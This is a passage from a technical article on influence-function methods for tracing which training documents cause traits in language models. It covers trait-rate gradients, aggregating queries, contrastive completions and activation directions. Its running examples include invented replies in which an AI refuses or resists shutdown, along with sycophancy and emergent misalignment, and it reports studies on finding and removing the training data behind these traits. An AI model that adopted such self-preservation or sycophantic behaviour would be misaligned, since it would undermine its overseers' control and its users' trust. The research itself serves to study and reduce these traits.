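This is the identity behind the trait gradient given earlier. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives it for probability distributions in general, and in reinforcement learning it is called the policy gradient. It does not require a derivative of s, so the judge can be another language model, a program that runs code, or a person. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use it in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* to choose training data for goals such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests. They report that this produces better models than methods that use the loss on reference answers.

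Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is because probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log p over the model's own responses is Σ_y ∇p = ∇1 = 0.

Now let the trait be a yes/no matter, with s = 1 for responses that show it and s = 0 for the rest, and let r be its rate. Write μ₁ for the mean gradient of completions with the trait and μ₀ for that of completions without it. The identity gives ∇r = r μ₁, and the zero average gives r μ₁ + (1 − r) μ₀ = 0. Combining them,

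∇r = r(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The query for a trait's rate is a difference between two groups of completions, multiplied by a factor that depends on how common the trait is.

If the model's responses have the same layout whether or not they show the trait, layout contributes nothing to μ₁ − μ₀. The toy query had a format part because the researcher wrote the completions, and the zero average holds only for responses sampled from the model itself.

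When a researcher averages over many prompts, the factor r(1 − r) sets the weight of each one. It is 0.25 for a prompt that elicits the trait half the time and 0.0196 for one that elicits it 2% of the time, so the first counts about 13 times as much. At a rate of 100%, the factor is zero. This is a problem for traits like the ones Zeng and colleagues found in nearly all of a model's responses, because training data must have produced them but the gradient of their rate is almost zero. Using the log-odds of the trait, log(r/(1 − r)), as the query removes the factor and leaves μ₁ − μ₀. The query then measures how documents shift the odds on each prompt, not how they change the overall rate.

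### Why the samples must be on-policy, and how many it takes

The derivation weights each response by its probability under the model whose gradient is taken, so samples from another model have the wrong weights. In principle the researcher can correct this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but for long responses the ratios become extreme. If the model under study gives each of 200 tokens 0.95 times the probability that the other model gives it, the ratio for the whole response is about 0.00004. A few responses with large ratios would then make up nearly the entire query.

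When a trait is rare, on-policy sampling requires many samples. With r = 0.02, a researcher who draws 100 responses can expect two that show the trait, with a 13% chance of getting none and a 27% chance of getting exactly one. With two, the estimate of μ₁ averages only two gradients, so its noise is just √2 times smaller than that of a single completion. Collecting 50 responses with the trait would take about 2,500 samples.

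Subtracting the mean score doesn't help much here. If completions with and without the trait have gradients of similar size, subtraction removes roughly a fraction r of the sampling variance, where r is the trait's rate. That is 90% for a trait with a rate of 0.9, but only 2% for this one. Finding prompts where the trait is more common helps more.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026), an open-source attribution library, includes a version of this query. The user samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one with a judge. The library then groups the responses by prompt and computes the gradient of the loss from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

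### Means, maxima and merged rankings

Summing m queries gives the same ranking as averaging them, because every document's score is m times larger. The ranking does depend on how much weight each completion has. Long completions usually count for more, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the token gradients were independent, a 400-token completion would have a gradient four times as large as a 25-token one.

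Dividing each log-probability by its number of tokens reverses the imbalance, and the short completion's gradient becomes four times as large. A length-weighted mean multiplies these per-token averages by the number of tokens, so it ranks documents as the plain sum does. The researcher can give all completions equal weight by scaling each query gradient to norm 1 before averaging, which is an option in Bergson.

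Any such average can hide a trait that has several distinct triggers. Consider three more invented documents, scored on five prompts that elicit self-preservation talk:

| Document | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, a story about a replaced robot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| F, a collection of pleas for life | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
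| G, a debate about machine rights | 6 | −6 | 5 | −5 | −1 | −0.2 | 6 |

Suppose prompt 1 is the only one that mentions a replacement. E is by far the strongest source of the trait on that prompt, but its mean is lower than F's. With 50 prompts instead of five, E's mean would be 0.2, and E could be hard to distinguish from thousands of unrelated documents. G has large effects that nearly cancel in the mean, as could happen with the three kinds of sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured.

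Taking the maximum over the prompts ranks E first. Xia and colleagues combine the two rules. They average the gradients within each subtask of a benchmark, such as one of the 57 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU, and then give each training example its highest score on any subtask. This suits their aim of finding examples that help with at least one subtask. For a trait, the equivalent is to average over prompts with the same trigger and then take the maximum over triggers.

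The maximum can't be computed from a single query gradient, so it requires every document's score on every prompt. It can also be high by chance. If a document's scores on 50 prompts are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be about 2.2 on average, while the mean will stay close to 0. In the table, the maximum ranks G above F even though G lowers the trait overall.

Scores from different prompts may not be on the same scale either. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the LESS rule to seven benchmarks and found that it chose the most examples for MMLU. The extra examples did not help, as the model trained on the selected tenth of the data scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 for a random tenth. To correct the imbalance, the researchers first standardise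 each column of the table by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both steps can change the ranking if the query takes the maximum across prompts, but only the division can if it takes the average, because the subtraction then shifts all documents by the same amount.

Merging rankings avoids the problem of scale. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called round-robin, which goes through the queries in turn and takes the highest-scoring remaining document for each. In the example, it would choose E for prompt 1, F for prompt 2 and G for prompt 3. Every trigger gets a document near the top, but so does every useless prompt, and a document's position depends partly on the order of the prompts. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that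 round-robin tended to do best when choosing small training sets, while the maximum often did poorly.

Vitel and Chhabra tested a voting rule for finding mislabelled training examples. For each validation example and layer, the most suspect training example gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on. On Mistral 7B, removing the examples with the most votes generally gave better accuracy than averaging for two influence methods, but worse accuracy for cosines. The rule combines votes across layers as well as validation examples, so the gain might not carry over to combining prompts alone.

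These experiments mostly evaluate a rule by the model it helps to train. A good training set needs variety, so the best rule for choosing one may be wrong for attribution, which is meant to identify causes. For a trait, the mean is a sensible default because it corresponds to a definite quantity, and the researcher can check it against the table of separate scores. If documents that rank highly for some prompts rank low for others, the prompts probably have different sources, and the researcher should report a ranking for each group of prompts.

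### A query for emergent misalignment

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the expected-score query on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field starts to give harmful responses on unrelated subjects. They trained on wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education, with 5,900 examples for each field. Most experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

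To build the query, the researchers took 44 prompts that have little to do with the training data, including questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. They sampled 10 completions per prompt from the misaligned model, 440 in all, and had Qwen 3 32B rate each one from 0 to 9 for how well it agreed with human values. They subtracted each prompt's mean rating from the ratings of its completions and used the differences to weight the completions' gradients.

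Suppose a prompt had only three completions, rated 1, 2 and 9. Subtracting their mean, 4, gives weights of −3, −2 and 5. Reversing the signs gives a query for misalignment, whose value rises when the two bad completions become more probable and the good one less probable. Features that all the completions share, such as being in English, tend to cancel. If the judge gives every completion of a prompt the same rating, the weights are all zero and the prompt adds nothing to the query.

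The researchers computed influence scores with EK-FAC and, separately, with gradient cosines. To check the scores, they removed part of the training data, retrained the model and counted the completions rated below 3 as misaligned. Each experiment consisted of 12 training runs, combining four initialisations with three orderings of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. The table shows approximate results for career advice.

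| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned completions |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | Barely changed |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | 47% |

All of the examples were bad advice, so the influence scores must have reflected differences among them that mattered for the trait. When the researchers trained separate models on each tenth of the data, ranked by influence, misalignment generally rose with influence across the ranking. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

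Results for the other two fields were similar, and EK-FAC was only slightly better than cosines. Ranking examples by training loss or length predicted little. The researchers also tested a mix of good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest, which suggests that recognising harmful text is a different task from finding what causes a harmful trait.

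The researchers used the same 44 prompts to build and test the query, so part of the effect could have been specific to those prompts. They repeated the scoring with only 22 or 36 of the prompts and got very similar results on the full set. They also built separate queries from three groups of prompts, covering persona and worldview, everyday advice, and safety. This is a stronger check because each query can be tested on prompts it didn't include. Each query still predicted misalignment on the other groups and did slightly better on its own. For this trait, misalignment seems to have largely the same sources across triggers, so averaging over them probably hid little.

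Scores from one model were less useful for another. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally produced a smaller gap between removing the most and the least influential examples than filtering with OLMo's own scores. On career and education advice, some pairs of models even had negatively correlated scores, whereas different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Both the completions and the document gradients changed with the model, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in usefulness came from off-policy completions.

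It is less clear what the high-scoring examples have in common. One tells a would-be programmer to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting, while a low-scoring one merely recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by such properties had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence. An example's influence may also partly reflect how well it teaches a model to give bad advice in general. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad answers to questions in the training field slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

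The study shows that an aggregated query can find examples that change a trait. It didn't include a query made from a single completion, so it doesn't show how much of that success came from the aggregation.

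## Contrasting completions with and without the trait

Averaging over five prompts removed most of the shutdown topic from the toy query but left the chat layout, because all five completions shared it. A researcher can remove a shared feature more directly by subtracting a completion that has the feature but lacks the trait. The gradient of a trait's rate is already a difference of this kind, between two groups of sampled completions. In a contrastive query, the researcher chooses which completions to compare, which controls what the query leaves out.

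### What the subtraction cancels

Let y⁺ be a completion with the trait (the positive) and y⁻ a matched completion without it (the negative), usually for the same prompt x. The contrastive query is

f_c(θ) = log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x)

and its gradient is

∇f_c(θ) = ∇ log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p_θ(y⁻ | x)

Influence is linear in the query, so the scores subtract in the same way:

I_c(d) = I₊(d) − I₋(d)

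A document gets a positive score if giving it more weight in training would make y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻. Subtracting the activations for y⁻ from those for y⁺, instead of subtracting their gradients, gives a trait direction.

The terms for words that both completions share at the start cancel exactly, because the model predicts those words from the same preceding text. One reply to the request for handover notes begins "I can write them, but I'd rather you kept me running", and the near miss begins "I can write them, but I'd keep this model running". The terms for "I can write them, but I'd" therefore cancel. After that point, even a shared word such as "running" follows different text in each reply, so its two terms cancel only in part. Any other difference, such as the near miss's mention of another week, stays in the query along with the trait.

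With single-token completions, such as the letters A and B, the subtraction removes even more. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. That term is the same for both letters, so the contrast is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose again that the model gives A a probability of 0.06 and B 0.02. A document that lowered the combined probability of all other tokens, which is 0.92, could raise the log-probabilities of A and B equally, and this would leave the contrast unchanged.

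If A and B were the only possible answers, the subtraction would not change the ranking. With p(B) = 1 − p(A), the gradient of the contrast is ∇ log p(A) divided by 1 − p(A), so it points in the same direction as the gradient for A alone. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) suggests that this is why contrasts had received little attention in earlier work, which mostly dealt with classifiers. A language model has many possible outputs, so making one answer less likely need not make any particular alternative more likely.

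### Tracing errors with corrected answers

Ladhak and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that cause a summarisation model to state things that aren't in the article. Their positive example is the model's faulty summary, and their negative example is the same summary corrected by a person with as few changes as possible.

To test the idea, they planted errors in a news dataset. In one experiment they changed "London" to "Belfast" in 1,234 reference summaries, about 0.6% of the training data. They then took five summaries in which the trained model made this mistake, changed "Belfast" back to "London" to create the negatives, and ranked the training examples. The table gives the average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. TracIn is an older method that sums gradient dot products from several points in training.

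| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
| Without the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8 |

The full method takes a few gradient steps towards the faulty summaries and, from the same starting point, a few towards the corrected ones, rather than using the influence formula directly. Each training example's score is the difference between its losses under the two resulting models, which is close to a difference of gradient dot products when the steps are small. A classifier then learns to separate the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest. It is not entirely clear from the description of the ablation whether the row without the contrast also lacks the classifier. Either way, removing the contrast lowered performance by more than 68 points.

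The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 summaries of *New York Times* articles in which a model had introduced people's names that weren't in the article. They removed the 50,000 training examples with the highest scores and retrained, and the rate of such names fell from 18.05% to 5.24%. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn lowered it only to 17.86%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contrast rather than from the method's other parts. Also, the pairs for the planted errors differed by a single place name, and few pairs for a trait will differ by so little.

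### The toy example with a negative

In the toy example, the positive is the refusal to be shut down, with the gradient (1, 3, 1) for trait, topic and format. The negative is a reply that accepts the shutdown. It has the same chat layout and slightly fewer words about the shutdown, so its gradient is (0, 2, 1). Subtracting this from the positive's gradient gives the contrastive query (1, 1, 0). The last column of the table averages five such contrasts, one for each of the five earlier prompts. Every negative has 2 units of its own topic, so the mean query is (1, 0.6, 1) − (0, 0.4, 1) = (1, 0.2, 0).

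| Document | Score for refusal | Score for acceptance | Contrast | Mean contrast over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, story of the pleading AI | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| B, shutdown manual | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C, essay on clinging to life | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D, generic chat | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The generic chat's score drops to zero because it raises the likelihood of both replies equally. With a single contrast, the manual still ranks above the essay because one unit of topic is left over. Averaging over contrasts shrinks that remainder, so the essay, which has the largest trait part, ranks first.

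The result changes if the researcher first scales each query gradient to unit length, as some tools allow. The refusal's gradient has length √11 and the acceptance's √5. After scaling, the gradients are about (0.30, 0.90, 0.30) and (0, 0.89, 0.45), and their difference is (0.30, 0.01, −0.15). On the single pair, the essay now scores 0.76, the story 0.49, the manual −0.11 and the generic chat −1.02.

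Scaling made the topic parts nearly equal only by luck, and the format parts, which were equal before, no longer cancel. The generic chat therefore seems to suppress the trait strongly, even though giving it more weight would not change the ratio of the two replies' probabilities. Scaling first in effect changes the query to log p(y⁺) − 1.48 log p(y⁻), which no longer measures how much the model favours one reply over the other. Subtracting two cosines causes the same problem. To give every prompt equal weight, the researcher should subtract first and then scale each difference.

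### Choosing the negative

An acceptance in similar words is only one possible negative. The next table pairs the same positive, the refusal, with three other negatives, all invented.

| Negative | Gradient | Contrastive query | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit, accepts the shutdown | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral answer, doesn't mention the shutdown | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0) | 11 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
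| Opposite trait, longs for the shutdown | (−1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer from an earlier checkpoint, no chat layout | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Ladhak and colleagues recommend a minimal edit for generated text because a prompt has many valid answers, and the one closest to the positive completion has the fewest differences unrelated to the trait. But only a few words then separate the two completions, so the query may find training data related to those words instead of the trait. Writing several edits with different wording reduces this risk.

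A neutral answer is what the model would ordinarily say. It is easy to sample, and it suits a researcher who wants to know why the model showed the trait instead of giving its usual reply. But it often differs in topic as well as in the trait. In the table, this means the whole topic part stays in the query and the manual ranks first again.

Using the opposite trait as the negative doubles the trait part of the query, which helps when the trait is weak. It also assumes that the trait and its opposite lie on one scale. If the negative for sycophancy is harsh criticism, a document that only makes the model less harsh could rank as a source of sycophancy.

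The answer from an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before some stage of training) suits questions about what that stage changed. But if the stage was fine-tuning, it may have changed the layout, length and tone of every response. The generic chat ranks first in the table because it helps teach the layout. The earlier checkpoint's answer may also be improbable under the finished model, which gives it a large gradient.

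If a researcher instead subtracts the earlier checkpoint's log-probability of the *same* completion, the ranking is the same as for the positive completion alone. The difference shows how much training raised the log-probability, but the earlier checkpoint's parameters are fixed, so the subtracted term is a constant with no gradient.

The two completions don't always need the same prompt. For sycophancy under pushback, the positive and the near miss contain the same apology in different conversations. Subtracting one from the other removes the apology and keeps the difference between giving in wrongly and giving in rightly. It also keeps the difference between the numbers 14 and 12, so the researcher should vary which number is correct.

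### Raising the positive or lowering the negative

A contrastive score doesn't show which completion a document affects. The following three invented documents have the same score:

| Document | Effect on positive, I₊ | Effect on negative, I₋ | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| J | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| K | −2 | −7 | 5 |

H makes the completion with the trait more probable, which is what people usually mean by a source. J only makes one trait-free completion less probable. If that completion is "Go ahead and shut me down", J might lead the model to accept shutdown in different words, without changing the trait. K makes both completions less probable.

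Documents like K could realistically occur, because training on a contrast can have this effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this gap widened while both log-probabilities fell in GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 preference pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average for the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that when both probabilities fall, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair.

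The logarithm gives extra weight to the less probable completion. A drop of 0.001 in probability changes the log-probability by about 0.002 if the completion started at 0.5, and by about 0.1 if it started at 0.01. When the positive completion is common and the negative is rare, a small change in the negative's probability can outweigh a much larger change in the positive's.

The remedy, which takes little extra compute, is to score y⁺ and y⁻ as separate queries, keep both scores for each document, and subtract afterwards. A document that ranks highly because of I₊ is better evidence about where the trait came from than one that ranks highly only because of I₋. Using several trait-free completions for each y⁺ also helps, because if a document makes one less likely and another more likely, those effects tend to cancel.

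### A controlled test on grammar and facts

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of what the subtraction adds. They chose properties that they could filter out of a training corpus, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one model on the full corpus and, for each property, another on only the sentences without it. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed in the property, one correct and one incorrect. They counted an item as attributable to the removed sentences if the full-corpus model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one and the filtered-corpus model didn't.

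The models had the architecture of GPT-2 small or medium, and the researchers trained them from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. There were four grammatical properties:

- *There* with quantifiers, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".
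- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".

For each attributable item, the researchers ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared three approximations of the Hessian. GradSim replaces it with the identity matrix, TrackStar estimates it from the average products of compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker approximation. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last column compares this contrast with ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, using K-FAC.

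| Property | Items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | Effect of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Similar ranking |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Similar ranking |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Much higher precision |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | Much higher precision |

The factual test used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland and drew the wrong answer from a list of alternatives. A sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities. Precision was lower here, at no more than 35% for the 5.6-billion-token model and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. The contrast again produced a sentence ranking similar to that from the correct answer alone.

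The contrast was therefore essential in two of the five settings and made little difference in the other three. For negative polarity items and reflexives, ranking by the contrast beat both ranking by the correct sentence and ranking by how much a document lowered the incorrect one. The incorrect sentence contributed less than the correct one in every setting. Sindlinger and colleagues' explanation is that the correct form is a definite target, while an incorrect form is one of many.

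A simple keyword search beat every influence method on reflexives, with 100% precision. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their keyword scores amounts to searching for "himself". Pairs that differ in one telltale word are therefore a poor test of a contrastive query, because a method can rank training examples very well on them without using any information from the model.

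Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For instance, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could partly support "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten K-FAC sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Low precision therefore doesn't always mean the ranking is wrong.

The scores were cosines, so the researchers in effect scaled each query gradient to unit length before subtracting. This probably did little harm, because the sentences in each pair are nearly identical and should have gradients of similar length. A bigger limitation is that they trained each model with only one random seed and tested negative polarity on only 33 items.

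The experiment covered grammar and facts, so applying its result to traits is an inference. Whether a reflexive or polarity item is correct depends on other words in the sentence. Sycophancy under pushback is similar, since "You're right, I apologise" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. A contrast would probably matter a great deal for a trait that depends on context like this. It might matter less for pleading, where the words themselves reveal the trait.

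### Length and fluency

A difference in length can undo the benefit of a good negative. If the refusal in the toy example had included an extra sentence of ordinary chat, its gradient might have been (1, 3, 2). Subtracting (0, 2, 1) would leave (1, 1, 1), and the generic chat would again rank first. The length-bias query of Min and colleagues, which also contrasted two responses, showed how strongly length can affect a ranking.

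Dividing each log-probability by its number of tokens doesn't solve this. Suppose the positive has 60 tokens, the negative has 20, and both open with the same ten words. Those words would cancel without the division, but now each of their tokens has a weight of 1/60 in the positive and 1/20 in the negative, leaving a net weight of −1/30. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that such averages depend on how the tokeniser splits words. Their tokeniser split "only" into two tokens and kept "even" as one, so a comparison of sentences containing these words would partly measure the split. Choosing completions of similar length, or keeping only the tokens where they differ in the trait, is better.

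Fluency matters for the same reason as in any written completion, but its effect can change sign in a contrast. If the completion without the trait is a person's awkward edit, documents that make its odd words less probable may rank as sources of the trait.

Sindlinger and colleagues encountered a related problem with a standard set of test sentences for negative polarity. One pair contrasts "Many skateboards also roll" with the ungrammatical "Many skateboards ever roll". The filtered model's training data did not contain "ever", so the model gave the second sentence a low probability for that reason alone and appeared to have learned the rule. It scored higher than the full model on such pairs, and the researchers switched to other sentences.

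A quick check is to compare the average log-probability per token of the two completions. If the positive completion averages −1 and the negative −4, the negative needs rewriting. Sampling both from the model under study usually brings the averages closer, if the model gives both kinds of answer.

### Contrasts between whole sets

When matched pairs are hard to write, a researcher can subtract the average gradient of one set of completions from that of another. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, do this for toxic language. They first tried toxic completions sampled from the model itself but found too few and too little variety, so they used examples from a public benchmark and sorted them with a toxicity classifier. The query is

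f(θ) = mean of log p_θ over toxic completions − mean of log p_θ over non-toxic completions

They introduced the subtraction because high-influence documents often contained punctuation and common words like "the", which are unrelated to toxicity. Subtracting the averages should cancel such words even though the examples aren't paired. It won't cancel topics that are more common in toxic text, such as politics or sex, because the two sets come from different prompts.

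Coalson and colleagues also tested a query averaged over toxic completions only, without the subtraction. They used it to filter a billion tokens of web text and retrained a 160-million-parameter model on the rest. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced toxicity by 33% but raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 21%.

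Their full method did much better. For each prompt they sampled 25 completions and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of these scores fell from 0.557 to 0.101, while filtering the data with the same classifier that measured the outcome lowered it to 0.339. But the full method also selects individual tokens, favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, and trains the model against the selected text instead of removing it. In preliminary tests, simply choosing the tokens with the highest contrastive scores didn't work. The results therefore don't show how much the contrast contributed.

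*IF-GUIDE* includes a minus sign in its basic influence formula but omits it from the formula for the contrast. As printed, the contrast formula would give the highest scores to text that makes toxic completions less probable. This is presumably a notation error, since training against the selected tokens did reduce toxicity, but anyone who reuses the formula should check its sign.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combine matched pairs in a different way. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models with 67 million parameters each, using pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each pair they compute the margin m, which is the contrastive query defined above, and turn it into a loss:

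ℓ = −log σ(m), with the gradient ∇ℓ = −σ(−m) ∇m

Here σ(−m) is the probability of the incorrect sentence if the model had to choose between the two. It gives a pair more weight the more unsure or wrong the model is. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 and one with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as much. The researchers average the loss over the pairs of each type and then over the types.

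For grammar, this focuses the query on rules the model has learned poorly. For a trait, it would put the most weight on prompts where the model still prefers the trait-free answer, and very little on those where the trait is strongest. That suits a search for documents that could strengthen a weak trait. To explain a trait the model already shows clearly, the plain difference is better because it weights all prompts equally.

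Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the training sentence's gradient but left the query's gradient alone, so the two halves of each pair kept their relative weights. They then excluded from the ranking all sentences that directly showed the phenomenon, and retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Accuracy on new pairs fell further than after removing similar sentences chosen at random, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3.

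The study did not test a query made from the correct sentences alone, so it supports contrastive queries without showing that the subtraction was necessary. It does show that the top documents may bear little resemblance to the behaviour. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, direct examples made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences before the researchers removed them. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect ones. If the same is true of traits, many documents that make a model sycophantic may contain no flattery, and someone reading the top of the ranking could easily dismiss them as mistakes.

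## Using a trait direction as the query

The queries described so far all measure the probability of particular words. Subtracting a matched completion removes much of what those words convey besides the trait, but good matches can be hard to write. A query can instead use the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for every token as the model reads a text. If the activations differ consistently between sycophantic and honest replies, the difference defines a trait direction, and the activation along that direction can serve as the query.

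### Building the direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) outlines an automated way to build a direction from a trait's name and description. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods on 240 traits and published their prompts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Have a language model write pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), a list of questions and a judge prompt. Lu and colleagues' template asks for five pairs and 40 questions. For "impolite", one system prompt demands harsh replies and the other demands polite ones.
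2. Sample the model's responses to every question under every system prompt. With five pairs and 40 questions, this gives at least 400 responses.
3. Score the responses with the judge and discard those that don't follow their system prompt.
4. For each remaining response, average the activations over the response tokens.
5. Average these within each group, and subtract the trait-free mean from the mean for the trait.
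6. Do this at several layers, steer the model with each vector, and keep the layer where steering changes the trait most without spoiling the text.

Writing ā_ℓ for a response's average activation at layer ℓ, the direction is

v_ℓ = mean of ā_ℓ with the trait − mean of ā_ℓ without it

Both groups answer the same questions, so their topics largely cancel. But if the model refuses to be harsh on half of the questions and the judge discards those responses, the two groups no longer cover the same topics. Keeping only the questions with usable responses in both groups restores the match.

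Step 4 leaves out the activations on the system prompt, but the response activations still depend on that prompt. The direction may therefore include something like "following an instruction to be rude". To reduce this, a researcher can run the same responses through the model without the system prompt and record those activations instead.

### Checking the direction

Steering is the standard way to check that a vector affects its trait. When Anthropic added the "evil" vector to a model's activations, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. But a vector that combined a trait with a chatty layout would also pass this check, so the researcher should also test whether steering changes the length, layout or other traits of the responses.

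Anthropic also tried system prompts that encouraged a trait to varying degrees. Even before the response began, the "evil" vector was more active on prompts that led to evil responses. A stricter check would use near misses, such as the honest apology in the pushback example.

The best layer can depend on the task. Lu and colleagues mostly analysed the middle layer of each model. But when they limited how far activations could move from the model's usual persona, they got the best results from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. If two plausible layers give very different document rankings, the researcher should report both rankings.

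### Probes and sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labels, such as "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic". It usually has the form

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction. The query should be w · a rather than the probability p, because p barely changes once the probe is confident. The slope of σ is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

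A difference of means keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups. A probe gives more weight to whatever reliably separates the labelled examples, which can be a quirk of the dataset. If all the sycophantic examples and none of the others ended with an exclamation mark, the probe could classify every example correctly without detecting sycophancy.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without trait labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, but someone has to read the texts that activate the feature to work out what it represents. One feature may represent only flattery, and another all praise, deserved or not. In many SAEs, an inactive feature has no gradient, so the researcher needs texts that activate it.

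A difference of means is the most natural choice for a trait that already has a definition and a judge. SAE features are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### The Concept Influence formula

Kowal and colleagues use any of these directions in the standard influence formula. Let x now be a whole text, consisting of a prompt and a response. The query is the activation along v when the model reads x:

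f_v(θ) = v · a_ℓ(x, θ)

Its gradient takes the place of the gradient of a log-probability:

I_v(d) = ∇f_v(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

A positive score means that more weight on document d would raise the activation along v on this text. If the researcher built v by averaging over response tokens, a_ℓ should be an average over response tokens too.

The chain rule splits the query gradient into two parts:

∇f_v(θ) = J_ℓ(x)ᵀ v

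Here J_ℓ(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in the activation changes with each parameter. The Jacobian depends on the text x, while the vector v is the same for every text.

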